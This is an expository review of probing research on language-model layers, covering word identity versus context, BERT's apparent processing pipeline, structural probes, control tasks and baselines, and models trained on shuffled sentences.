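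The probes also differ in whether they can identify words missing from their training data. Li and Subramani's linear probe learns separate weights for each base form, so it can't predict one it wasn't trained on. Rizwan and colleagues' probe uses a single map for all tokens and the model's existing embeddings as the possible answers, so in principle it can recover a token absent from training, but it will fail if different words need different maps. Both studies found a dip at mid-depth followed by a partial recovery in Gemma models, which makes it less likely that the dip comes from the choice of probe.

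### When shared words outweigh meaning

Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether sentences with the same meaning had more similar vectors than sentences with the same words. Each test used an anchor sentence, a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a distractor that reused most of the anchor's words but meant something else. They represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors or by its last token's vector, scaled to length 1. A test counts as a success if the anchor and the paraphrase are the closest pair:

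success rate = share of tests in which D(a, p) < D(a, x) and D(a, p) < D(p, x)

D is the distance between two sentence vectors, a is the anchor, p is the paraphrase, and x is the distractor. If the three distances were in random order, the success rate would be one third.

One of the tests has these sentences:

- Anchor: "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake."
- Paraphrase: "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon."
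- Distractor: "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake."

The anchor and the distractor contain the same words in a different order. Llama and Gemma use position only inside attention, so at layer 0 the distance between the two averages is 0. The paraphrase has some different words, so it is further from the anchor and the test must fail. Later layers can separate the anchor from the distractor, because attention can add information to the vector for "spoon" about whether the child is holding it or looking at it. If the anchor is 0.20 from the distractor and 0.30 from the paraphrase at some layer, the test still fails, although the vectors now reflect the difference in meaning.

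With averaged vectors, success often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. Failures were still common in the last layers on SugarCrepe++, a set of 4,752 tests that includes the cupcake example. Models trained to follow instructions did about as well as the original versions up to the middle layers and then improved faster. The embedding models were nearly perfect on another dataset, where the distractor usually names a different person or thing. On SugarCrepe++, they struggled when the distractor changed only an attribute or a relation, including who did what to whom.

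In the middle layers, the exact token is hardest to recover, yet shared words have the most influence on sentence similarity. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the model is re-encoding the words at this stage. Both results can hold because the two tests measure different things. To recover "spoon", the probe must distinguish it from every other token in the vocabulary, using one linear map. For a shared "spoon" to make two sentences similar, its vectors in the two sentences only have to be close. If a middle layer re-encodes "spoon" in much the same way in both, the sentences stay similar even if the probe can't decode the result. The same happens if "spoon" and "fork" become hard to tell apart, because two sentences containing "spoon" will still have similar vectors.

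A low score for token identity therefore doesn't rule out a lexical shortcut. A role probe can label "onion" as an object without identifying the exact word, if its vector still resembles those of "onion", "carrot" and other food words that were objects in the training sentences.

### Are the middle layers the best or the worst?

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested vectors from every layer of several models, including BERT, Pythia and Llama 3, on 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the model.

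Skean and colleagues explain this through compression. They measured prompt entropy, which is high when the token vectors of a text spread over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. It dropped sharply in Pythia's middle layers but stayed high in BERT. They argue that the middle layers of left-to-right models filter out noise and keep what matters for meaning.

Rizwan and colleagues found the same drop in entropy, but scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity stagnated or fell at that depth, between 40% and 60% of the way up the layers. The best scores usually came in the last few layers, though not always in the very last.

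Part of this disagreement comes from what counts as intermediate. Skean and colleagues count a layer 90% of the way up as intermediate, so both studies' results are consistent with the last layer often not being the best. The tasks differ too. Skean and colleagues tested classification, clustering and reranking (putting search results in order), and Rizwan and colleagues found no mid-depth dip for clustering or reranking. But both tested classification, and their results on it remain hard to reconcile. Model size may explain some of the difference, since Skean and colleagues did much of their detailed analysis on models with around 400 million weights or fewer, while Rizwan and colleagues used models with 3 to 12 billion.

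Low entropy is also weak evidence about what information a layer retains. At mid-depth in Pythia-6.9B, Li and Subramani found that a single direction accounted for at least 90% of the variation among vectors, yet a linear probe still identified 87% of base forms. A few very large vector entries can dominate such measures. The largest reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30–40 in a Llama model. Rizwan and colleagues also found the mid-depth dip in an embedding model whose entropy hardly changed with depth, so compression can't fully explain the dip.

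### Why the change isn't smooth

In BERT and GPT-2, a word's vectors vary more from sentence to sentence as depth increases, and its base form becomes steadily harder to identify. This fits fairly well with the idea that early layers are lexical and late layers contextual. The idea fits several newer models less well, because word identity becomes harder to read in their middle layers and then partly recovers. It also fails for words split into several pieces, because a probe can identify the word only after the model has added context from the earlier pieces.

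A word often remains easy to identify in the last layer, so it is misleading to suggest that context replaces it. In Qwen2.5-7B's last layer, a linear probe still finds the word's base form 78% of the time, so a probe for the word's role could still rely on word identity.

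## Grammar read from each layer on ordinary text

A word's base form usually becomes harder to read in deeper layers. Probe accuracy for grammatical properties, by contrast, typically starts fairly high at layer 0, climbs quickly over the next few layers, then flattens and often drops near the end. Researchers have drawn quite different conclusions from such curves, largely because they summarised the curves differently.

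### The pipeline in BERT

Older language software often worked as a pipeline. One program labelled parts of speech, the next worked out the sentence's structure, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for this order in BERT's layers.

They used eight tasks in a format called edge probing, in which the probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label. For part of speech, the stretch is one word. For dependencies, the probe might receive the vectors for "chef" and "chopped" and have to predict the label nsubj. The probe is given two words that are already known to be connected, so it predicts only the type of connection.

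Tenney and colleagues measured depth in two ways. In the first, a single probe receives a weighted average of all the layers and learns the weights during training:

mixed vector = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

centre of gravity = 0 × s₀ + 1 × s₁ + … + L × s_L

Here h₀ to h_L are a token's vectors at each layer, s₀ to s_L are positive weights that add to one, and γ is a learned scale. A high centre of gravity means the probe relied mostly on late layers.

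The second measure uses a series of probes. The first receives layer 0, the next receives a mix of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. Each layer's gain is the improvement in score when it joins the mix:

expected layer = sum of (layer number × gain) ÷ sum of gains

Here is a small example with invented scores for a four-layer model:

| Layers available | Score | Gain | Layer × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
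| 0 | 80 | – | – |
| 0–1 | 88 | 8 | 8 |
| 0–2 | 92 | 4 | 8 |
| 0–3 | 94 | 2 | 6 |
| 0–4 | 95 | 1 | 4 |

The gains add up to 15 and the last column to 26, so the expected layer is 26 ÷ 15, or about 1.7. The calculation leaves out the 80 points available at layer 0, so the measure locates only the improvement over the input embeddings.

In the 24-layer BERT, the expected layer was lowest for part of speech, at about 3, and rose through phrases, dependencies and semantic roles to above 9 for coreference. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT's layers follow the order of the traditional pipeline on average. In individual sentences, an early prediction, such as a word's category, sometimes changed after later layers had represented more of the meaning.

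*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, but even for a single task, part-of-speech tagging, the useful information was spread across different layers.

The two measures give very different depths for the same tasks. The largest gains mostly came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were highest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to "heuristic shortcuts", meaning that a probe can guess many examples from shallow statistics but needs later layers for harder ones.

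### Doubts about the order

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) tested the claim statistically. The expected layer followed the pipeline order closely, with a correlation of 0.933 across the eight tasks. The correlation for the centre of gravity was only 0.319, which is too weak to be good evidence with so few tasks. The evidence for a pipeline therefore comes mainly from the expected layer.

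Niu and colleagues argue that a task's expected layer depends on how evenly its gains are spread across the layers, as well as on how deep they occur. If all 24 layers contributed equally to a task, its expected layer would be 12.5, while a task with most of its gains in the first few layers would have a much lower one. The tasks at the end of the pipeline had more evenly spread gains, which by itself would raise their expected layers. All eight tasks had their largest gain in the first four layers, and six had it in layer 1. On this evidence, BERT could just as well handle syntax and meaning in parallel, with meaning spread more evenly across the layers.

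They also object to multiplying gains by layer numbers, since this treats the step from layer 1 to layer 2 as equal to the step from 11 to 12. That seems less serious if the result is only a rough description. Negative gains are a bigger problem. Scores often fell when a probe received an extra layer, and Tenney and colleagues suggest that the extra features led it to overfit. If a four-layer model gained 6 points at layer 1 and lost 2 at layer 4, its expected layer would be (6 − 8) ÷ (6 − 2) = −0.5, which is below the input.

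Niu and colleagues then re-examined published scores on ten sentence-level tasks. Accuracy on surface tasks, such as estimating a sentence's length, was highest in low layers. Accuracy on all three syntactic tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9 of the 12-layer BERT, but so did accuracy on four of the five tasks classed as semantic. Some of these peaks were nearly flat; for tense, accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11.

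Their own probe, GridLoc, learns separately for each sentence how much weight to put on each layer and each token. Across 20 random starting points, it again separated the surface tasks from the others but barely distinguished syntax from semantics. The layer with the most weight varied between sentences and between starting points, while the token with the most weight was much more stable. For example, when the task was to tell whether the subject was singular or plural, the probe put most of its weight on the subject noun at every layer. Researchers disagree about how well learned weights locate information, so these results don't settle where it is, but they do show that reporting a single layer leaves out a lot of variation.

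The choice of test sentences also affects the order. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, sorted the examples for seven tasks by context length, the distance between the first and last words involved. For dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and one other task, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts.

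Differences in length can reverse a comparison between tasks. At every range of lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities (names of people, places and so on). But dependencies had a higher one when Slobodkin and colleagues compared only long dependencies, of nine tokens or more, with only names with a length of 3 to 5. By varying the mix of lengths for each task, they could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. They recommend comparing tasks at matched lengths. Otherwise, a ranking may reflect how far apart the words in each dataset are.

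### Where accuracy peaks and where it rises

Papers on probing often report the layer with the highest accuracy. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that the layer where accuracy rises most matters too. In a traditional pipeline, we would locate part-of-speech tagging at the step that adds the tags, even if later steps keep them.

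They probed seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language, on two pairs of tasks. The first pair was part-of-speech tagging for words with their usual tag and for words with an unusual one. For example, if "walk" is mostly a verb, its noun tag in "a long walk" is unusual. The second pair was finding a word's parent in the dependency tree (the word it attaches to) and its grandparent (the parent's parent).

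To measure a layer's gain, Kunz and Kuhlmann gave a probe the vectors from that layer and the one below it together, then subtracted the accuracy of a probe with only the layer below. Information that simply carries over from the layer below therefore doesn't count. These are the averages over the seven models:

| Task | Layer with highest accuracy | Layer with largest gain | Share of all gains from layers 1–3 |
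|---|---|---|---|
| Usual part of speech | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Unusual part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Accuracy thus peaks near the middle of the model, while the largest gains come almost at the start. There is no contradiction, because accuracy at any layer is the starting accuracy plus all the gains and losses so far. With a gain defined simply as the change from one layer to the next:

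accuracy at layer i = accuracy at layer 0 + gain 1 + gain 2 + … + gain i

Accuracy keeps rising as long as each layer adds a gain, however small, so it can peak well after the layer with the largest gain. In the four-layer example, accuracy is highest at layer 4, but more than half of the total improvement comes from layer 1.

Unusual tags are especially relevant to lexical shortcuts because a rule that always picks a word's most common tag gets every one of them wrong. A probe therefore needs some context to do well on them. Accuracy on unusual tags peaks at a deeper layer than accuracy on usual tags, as one might expect, but the largest gain comes earlier, at layer 1 in five of the seven models. The preceding word is often enough to show that "walk" is a noun, and a single step of attention can bring in that information. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the most useful features for these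 tasks are "surprisingly shallow".

The pattern varied a lot between models. Layer 1 accounted for 55% of the gains on unusual tags in the Finnish model but only 3% in the Turkish one. The models differ in training data as well as language, so the cause is unclear.

### Recovering a sentence's tree

A probe that labels a given link doesn't show whether the vectors contain the tree itself. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested this using the distance between two words in a dependency tree, which is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef chopped the onion", "chef" is one link from "chopped" and two from "onion", and the two occurrences of "the" are four links apart.

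The structural probe is a matrix B that transforms every token vector in the same way. Training adjusts B so that the squared distance between two transformed vectors comes close to the distance in the tree:

d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

minimise, averaged over all pairs of words in each sentence: | tree distance(i, j) − d(i, j)² |

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors for words i and j at one layer. Squared distances suit trees well because they add up along a path if each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from "chef" to "onion" is then 1 + 1 = 2, the same as in the tree.

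To get a tree from the predicted distances, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They then measure the share of the correct links that this tree contains, called the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS). The correct tree for "The chef chopped the onion" has four links. If the spanning tree links "onion" to "chef" instead of "chopped" but gets the other three right, the UUAS is 75%.

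On newspaper text, linking each word to the next one scores 48.9%. ELMo's word vectors without context score 26.8%. Passing those vectors through an untrained recurrent layer, which mixes in context at random, raises the score to 59.8%. The best layers of the trained models score 77.0% for ELMo, 79.8% for the smaller BERT (layer 7) and 82.5% for the larger one (layer 15). The untrained layer is probably the fairest baseline, and the larger BERT scores about 23 points higher. In both BERT models, scores are highest around the middle layers.

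A matrix that reduced each vector to 64 or 128 numbers recovered the trees about as well as one that kept all 768 or 1,024. A vector can therefore hold a word's place in the tree and still have plenty of space for the word's identity.

A high UUAS is little evidence that a probe can identify grammatical roles, however. "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef" have trees of the same shape, so a probe could score 100% on both without distinguishing the subject from the object. Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict how many links separate each word from the root, and at its best layer it found the root about 90% of the time. These distances give the links a direction, from the verb down to the nouns, but don't show which noun is the subject. Word meanings may also help to show which words belong together, so later studies repeated the test on nonsense sentences.

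### Phrases before clauses

*Derivational Probing* (2025) combines the structural probe with the expected layer to find out at which layer each part of the tree becomes readable. It separates links inside phrases from links between the main verb and the words directly attached to it. In "The concert caused a major stir", the first kind joins "major" to "stir", and the second kind joins "concert" and "stir" to "caused".

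The researchers used 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences, with trees from an automatic parser. At each layer, they gave a structural probe a mix of that layer and all earlier ones, and computed UUAS separately for each part of the tree. In both sizes of BERT, the links to the main verb had a later expected layer than the links inside phrases, for all four common sentence patterns. BERT thus seems to assemble small phrases first and then connect them into a clause. In GPT-2, both kinds of link emerged at about the same depth. The two models' results aren't fully comparable, though, because GPT-2's vector for a subject can't contain anything about the verb that follows.

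Distance may explain part of the BERT result. "Major" is next to "stir", while "caused" is three words away. Slobodkin and colleagues found that longer dependencies tend to have a later expected layer. The Wikipedia comparison doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of a link's place in the tree.

The same study also tested whether timing matters for BERT's behaviour. The researchers built 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". The verb has to agree with "senators", although "architect" is closer. To score a sentence, they hid each word in turn and combined the probabilities BERT gave to the hidden words. The smaller BERT gave the correct sentence the higher score in 984 pairs, and the larger one did so in 983.

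The links to the main verb tended to form earlier in the smaller model's failures than in its successes, but later in the larger model's failures. *Derivational Probing* interprets this as evidence for an optimal range of layers, with errors on either side. Sixteen failures in one model and 17 in the other are weak support for that interpretation, especially since the two models show opposite patterns. Even a reliable difference would be only a correlation, since nobody changed the timing to see whether the errors changed too.

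### Newer models

Most of this work concerns BERT. *Echoes of BERT*, an earlier manuscript of Li and Subramani's study, reported a similar order in newer models, with syntax in early layers, meaning and named entities in the middle, and discourse in late layers. The published version covers only base forms and inflections, so it is not evidence for a full pipeline in newer models. The manuscript's result needs the same checks on spread and context length as the original BERT result.

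### Easy and hard cases in one average

All these measures average over words that behave very differently. In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) showed this without training a probe. They hid each of 55,590 tokens in a collection of web reviews and fed the vectors from every layer of the smaller BERT directly into the model's final prediction step. The expected layer was 3.68 for predicting a word of the right part of speech and 5.22 for predicting the exact word, broadly in line with the pipeline.

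But the figure for the exact word ranged from 2.08 for particles, such as the "to" in "to cook", to 8.05 for proper names. For personal pronouns it was 6.29 in subject position and 8.08 in object position, a difference that Aoyama and Schneider couldn't fully explain. BERT's training prepares only the last layer for this prediction step, so a poor prediction from a middle layer may just mean the information is in a different form there.

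An average score can also be high because the word alone is enough to decide most cases. Tenney and colleagues found that a probe gets about 89% of part-of-speech tags right from layer 0. Any improvement in later layers must come from the remaining 11%, and the overall score doesn't show which of those words improved.

The same problem affects probes for subjects and objects, since the words alone are usually enough to show who did what.

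## Baselines and controls for probes

The simplest comparison for a probe's score is the word-only baseline. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports this baseline as 89.9% for parts of speech in a newspaper corpus. Other comparisons test explanations this baseline leaves open, such as the probe memorising or using information about neighbouring words.

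### Random labels for each word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task to measure how well a probe can memorise which label goes with each word during its training.

They started with part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 tags in their corpus. For each word type, they drew a tag at random, with common tags more likely, and gave it to every token of that type. For example, "the" might be tagged as a number wherever it occurs, "onion" as a verb and "carrot" as a preposition. This task uses the same vectors, set of possible answers and kind of probe as the real one.

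The probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word from its vector and memorising that word's label. The rest of the sentence doesn't help, because "onion" is labelled a verb in every context. Similarity between words doesn't help either, because the labels for "onion" and "carrot" are unrelated. The probe can only guess the labels of words that never occurred in its training sentences, so its highest expected score is the share of test tokens whose word types appeared in training, plus the small share it guesses correctly.

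Hewitt and Liang then define:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo after the word embeddings. The figures are percentages:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

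The probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. But the large MLP probe also learned nearly all the random labels, so it could have scored highly on the real task by recognising words and remembering their tags. The control task shows that the probe had the capacity to do this, not that it did, but that capacity makes its 97.3% accuracy weak evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech.

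Even the linear probe learned 71.2% of the random labels. It has about 46,000 weights, and a few very common words make up a large share of any text, so memorizing the labels of those words is enough to label much of the text correctly.

Shrinking the hidden layer made the MLP probe much more selective while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it did not have the same effect. With a typical dropout setting, the large MLP probe's selectivity was 4.1.

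The larger probe, an MLP, also often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually tagged such names as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected signs of a plural and of a proper noun separately, then combined them. If so, the mistaken category came from the probe and not from ELMo.

### Comparing layers by selectivity

Several earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for tagging parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks, and added an untrained recurrent network that runs on ELMo's word embeddings. These are the results for linear probes:

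| Vectors | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than layer 2's, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses word identity to help predict the tag, and that word identity is easier to extract from layer 1. If so, layer 1's higher accuracy would not be evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

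Selectivity rises from layer 1 to layer 2 only because accuracy on the random labels falls by 6.0 points. Accuracy on the real tags also falls slightly. The comparison is therefore good evidence that words are harder to recognise in layer 2, and that the probe there has less opportunity to rely on them, but it doesn't show that layer 2 contains more grammatical information. The same caution applies when comparing layer 2 with the untrained network, which is almost as accurate but far less selective.

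### Selectivity rewards regular patterns

Li and Subramani also ran control tasks that gave each word form a random label. Selectivity was close to zero for base forms at all depths but between about 40 and 60 percentage points for inflection, even though the word form largely determines both.

The difference probably comes from how regular the two tasks are. The vectors for "walked", "jumped" and "chopped" have something in common, so a linear probe can learn one pattern and apply it to all past forms. In the control task, the labels are random, so the three words may have three different labels, which the probe has to learn one by one. Predicting base forms is almost as irregular as the control task, because there are thousands of possible answers, each shared by only a few word forms, and knowing that "walked" belongs to "walk" doesn't help with "jumped".

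Li and Subramani reasonably conclude from the low selectivity that surface correlations explain most of the accuracy for base forms. But the probe did well on both the real task and the control task, and both require it to recognise the word, so it would be wrong to conclude that the vectors lack the word's identity.

High selectivity is just as easy to misread. Suppose a probe for grammatical role learns that words for people are usually subjects and words for food are usually objects. Similar words have similar vectors even at layer 0, so the probe can easily learn this pattern. It might score 86% on real roles and 60% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26 points, without any information about the sentence. The probe would be relying on the kind of word, even though it hasn't memorised a role for each one. Only comparing it with the word-only baseline, or testing it on sentences in which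 the pattern fails, would reveal this.

### Random labels also test the model

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a random labelling. If so, the control score should depend mainly on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by comparing GPT-2 with a copy that had its weights reset to random values.

They used a linear probe, an MLP probe and a method of their own. Instead of training a separate classifier, their method places 200 learned vectors in front of the text and has GPT-2 itself produce the label as its next token. The table gives accuracy in percent:

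| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random labels | Reset copy, real tags | Reset copy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The MLP probe's accuracy on random labels drops from 69.6% to 45.7% when an untrained model replaces the trained one. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy on random labels depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. The ELMo results fit this, since the same linear probe learned random labels better from layer 1 than from layer 2.

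The two controls also rank the methods in opposite orders. On the reset copy, prompting barely beats the 12.6% scored by always giving the most common tag, so by that standard it learns the least by itself. By selectivity it is the worst of the three, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. A control score is therefore clear evidence about a probe's capacity only when the competing probes receive the same vectors. Even the two ordinary probes here received different vectors, because the linear one used GPT-2's last layer and the MLP used a mixture of layers.

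### Giving the probe the word as well

A more direct way to account for word identity is to train one probe on a layer's vectors and another on the word embeddings, then subtract the second score from the first. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this difference can be badly misleading, because the layer's probe may do well on exactly the cases that the word alone doesn't settle and poorly on the rest.

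In a hypothetical example, a text has 1,000 tokens, and the word alone determines the part-of-speech tag for 900 of them. The other 100 are words such as "walk", which are verbs in 60 cases and nouns in 40. A probe that receives only the word can tag 960 tokens correctly, or 96%, by labeling all the ambiguous words as verbs.

Suppose that one layer's vectors contain only whether an ambiguous word is a noun or a verb in its sentence. A probe on that layer gets all 100 ambiguous words right. For the rest it can only guess "noun", which is right 300 times, so it scores 40% overall. Subtracting gives 40 − 96 = −56 points, which makes the layer look worse than useless even though it contains all the information that the word lacks.

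Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe both vectors:

conditional score = score(word embedding and layer vector) − score(word embedding alone)

In the example, a probe given both inputs tags every token correctly, so the conditional score is 100 − 96 = 4 points. This is the percentage of tokens that need context to be tagged correctly.

Hewitt and colleagues measured the scores in bits of usable information for linear probes, and used ELMo's layer 0 as the word embedding:

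| Property | Layer 1, subtracting | Layer 2, subtracting | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, layer 1's lead over layer 2 shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of the lead was information that the word embedding could supply anyway. This partly supports Hewitt and Liang's explanation. For dependency labels, most of the lead remains.

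The method made a bigger difference in RoBERTa, which has 12 layers. With subtraction, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers. With conditional probing, the part-of-speech information absent from the embedding lasted much deeper into the network, while the information the embedding already provided faded. The differences between layers became smaller for dependency labels, and the curves hardly changed for named entities and sentiment.

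This is probably the best general tool for separating lexical information from context in a probe's score. For grammatical role, it would measure how much information about the role a layer adds to the embedding of "onion". But it counts anything missing from the embedding as an addition, including the identity of the next word and, if the embedding omits it, the word's position.

### Sentences in which the word gives nothing away

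Another option is to construct the sentences so that the word-only baseline is no better than chance. *Spying on your neighbors* (Klafka and Ettinger, 2020) does this with five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". It tests what the vector for one word reveals about another, for example whether the vector for "questioned" shows that the subject is singular. This test uses only past-tense verbs, so the verb's form is the same for singular and plural subjects.

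GloVe embeddings, which give each word type a fixed vector, served as a baseline. Probes trained on them scored at chance except when given the word that the question was about. Probes on GPT's vectors scored at chance for all words before that one, as expected for a left-to-right model. For words after the subject, they identified the subject's number, gender and animacy (whether it is a living thing) almost perfectly. In BERT's last layer, probes identified the subject's gender almost perfectly from its own vector, but only about 75% of the time from the other words' vectors.

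Because the probe fails on the embeddings, the information must have come from context, that is, from other tokens. This does not yet show that the model represents sentence structure, because the subject was always the second word. A model could have passed by copying features of the second word into the other vectors, without distinguishing subjects from objects.

### Networks that nobody has trained

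A network can mix information between words without any training, as Hewitt and Manning's untrained recurrent layer does. Zhang and Bowman used untrained networks to measure how much of a probe's success comes from this mixing alone.

They compared an untrained LSTM, the kind of recurrent network in ELMo, with LSTMs trained as language models, translators and so on. They probed for part of speech with MLP probes, using either all the labelled sentences or 1% of them, about 400:

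| Input to the probe | All training sentences | 1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Word's most common tag (no probe) | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Untrained network, layer 1 | 93.7–93.8% | 74.5% |
| Two-way language model, best layer | 96.9% | 94.8% |

With all the data, the untrained network beats the word-only rule by almost 4 points and comes within about 3 points of the trained model. Comparing the trained model only with the word-only rule would therefore make the benefit of training look more than twice as large as it is. With 1% of the data, the untrained network falls below the word-only rule, while the trained model loses only about 2 points.

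Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough examples, the probe memorised combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To check, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a vector. These probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one, so the trained models' advantage on tags can't come from preserving the identities of neighbouring words more clearly.

The advantage was larger for supertags, 1,327 detailed categories that encode how a word combines with others, such as whether a verb takes an object. The word-only rule scored 71.6%, the untrained network about 85% and the trained model 93.1%. Supertags largely determine a sentence's structure, so supertagging is more relevant to grammatical role than ordinary tagging is.

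Results from untrained networks vary, however. Random labels were easier to learn from Hewitt and Liang's untrained network than from ELMo, but much harder from Li and colleagues' reset GPT-2 than from the original. Hewitt and Liang's network kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, and the architectures also differ. A report that a model "beats a random baseline" therefore needs to state which weights were random.

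### Neighbouring words without structure

In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) turned Zhang and Bowman's test of nearby words into a general objection to probes. They trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from that word's BERT vector, choosing from 8,282 possible answers.

At layer 0 the probes identified neighbouring words only 6–12% of the time. Accuracy rose to 62.3% for the next word at layer 3 and to 51.2% for the previous word at layer 2. For words two places away, accuracy was highest at layer 6 (24.2%), and for words three places away, at layer 5 (14.7%). These figures probably understate what a probe can use, because knowing that the next word is "cooked" or something similar may be as useful as knowing that it is "chopped".

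Kunz and Kuhlmann propose the context-only hypothesis, which says that the probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. They argue that researchers should be able to reject this hypothesis before claiming to have found linguistic structure, and that none of the usual baselines allows them to do so. Word embeddings and random labels contain no information about the neighbours. An untrained network does contain this information, but it may be in a form that is harder for the probe to use than in a trained network. A trained model could therefore outperform the untrained one just by compressing the context better.

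They also suggest a different explanation for the apparent pipeline in BERT. Parts of speech depend mainly on the word and its immediate neighbours, which are easiest to read in early layers. Relations between words depend on a wider context, which is easiest to read in the middle layers. The usual order of tasks would then appear even if BERT had no stages devoted to tagging and parsing. Slobodkin and colleagues found effects of context length that make this explanation more plausible.

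In simple sentences, a probe may identify grammatical role from information about neighboring words, which is a serious alternative to the explanation that it detects a representation of the clause. If the vector for "onion" encodes that the next word is "chopped", the probe can correctly label "onion" as the subject of "The onion chopped the chef". This isn't a lexical shortcut in the usual sense, because the probe uses word order, but it may rely only on a verb appearing to the right. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers need sentences in which the nearest verb belongs to a different noun.

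Requiring every study to reject the hypothesis completely may be too strict, since syntax is itself a matter of which words stand where. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that vectors lie on a continuum, from those that leave the probe to learn everything to those that encode the answer explicitly, and that nobody has clearly defined where extraction ends and learning begins.

### Models trained on shuffled sentences

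An untrained network shows what the architecture provides by itself. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tried to remove only word order from training. They trained RoBERTa models from scratch on books and Wikipedia after shuffling each sentence so that no word stayed in its place. Such a model can still learn which words tend to occur in the same sentence. In other versions, they kept some word pairs or longer sequences together. They also trained one model on words drawn at random from the whole corpus according to their frequency.

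The researchers then probed all the models on ordinary English sentences. The table shows how often MLP probes gave the right part of speech and found the word's parent in the dependency tree:

| Training text | Part of speech | Parent in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 93.7% | 80.4% |
| Shuffled, some word pairs intact | 93.4% | 78.2% |
| Shuffled word by word | 88.6% | 69.3% |
| Random words from the corpus | 89.1% | 74.2% |

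A model trained on sentences with most of their word order destroyed does almost as well as the normal one. Even a model trained on random words does fairly well. It seems to be better at finding each word's parent in the parse tree than models trained on fully shuffled sentences, though the scores of the fully shuffled models varied a lot between training runs.

Tests without a probe showed that the probes had greatly understated the difference between the normal model and the fully shuffled one. Sinha and colleagues hid the verb in sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb, then checked whether each model gave a higher probability to the correct singular or plural form. The normal model was right 91.2% of the time and the fully shuffled one 59.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

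This is strong evidence that a good parsing score doesn't require a model that has learned English syntax. A likely reason is that the probe trains on ordinary sentences. If the vectors preserve the words and their positions, the probe itself can learn that a determiner usually attaches to a noun just after it.

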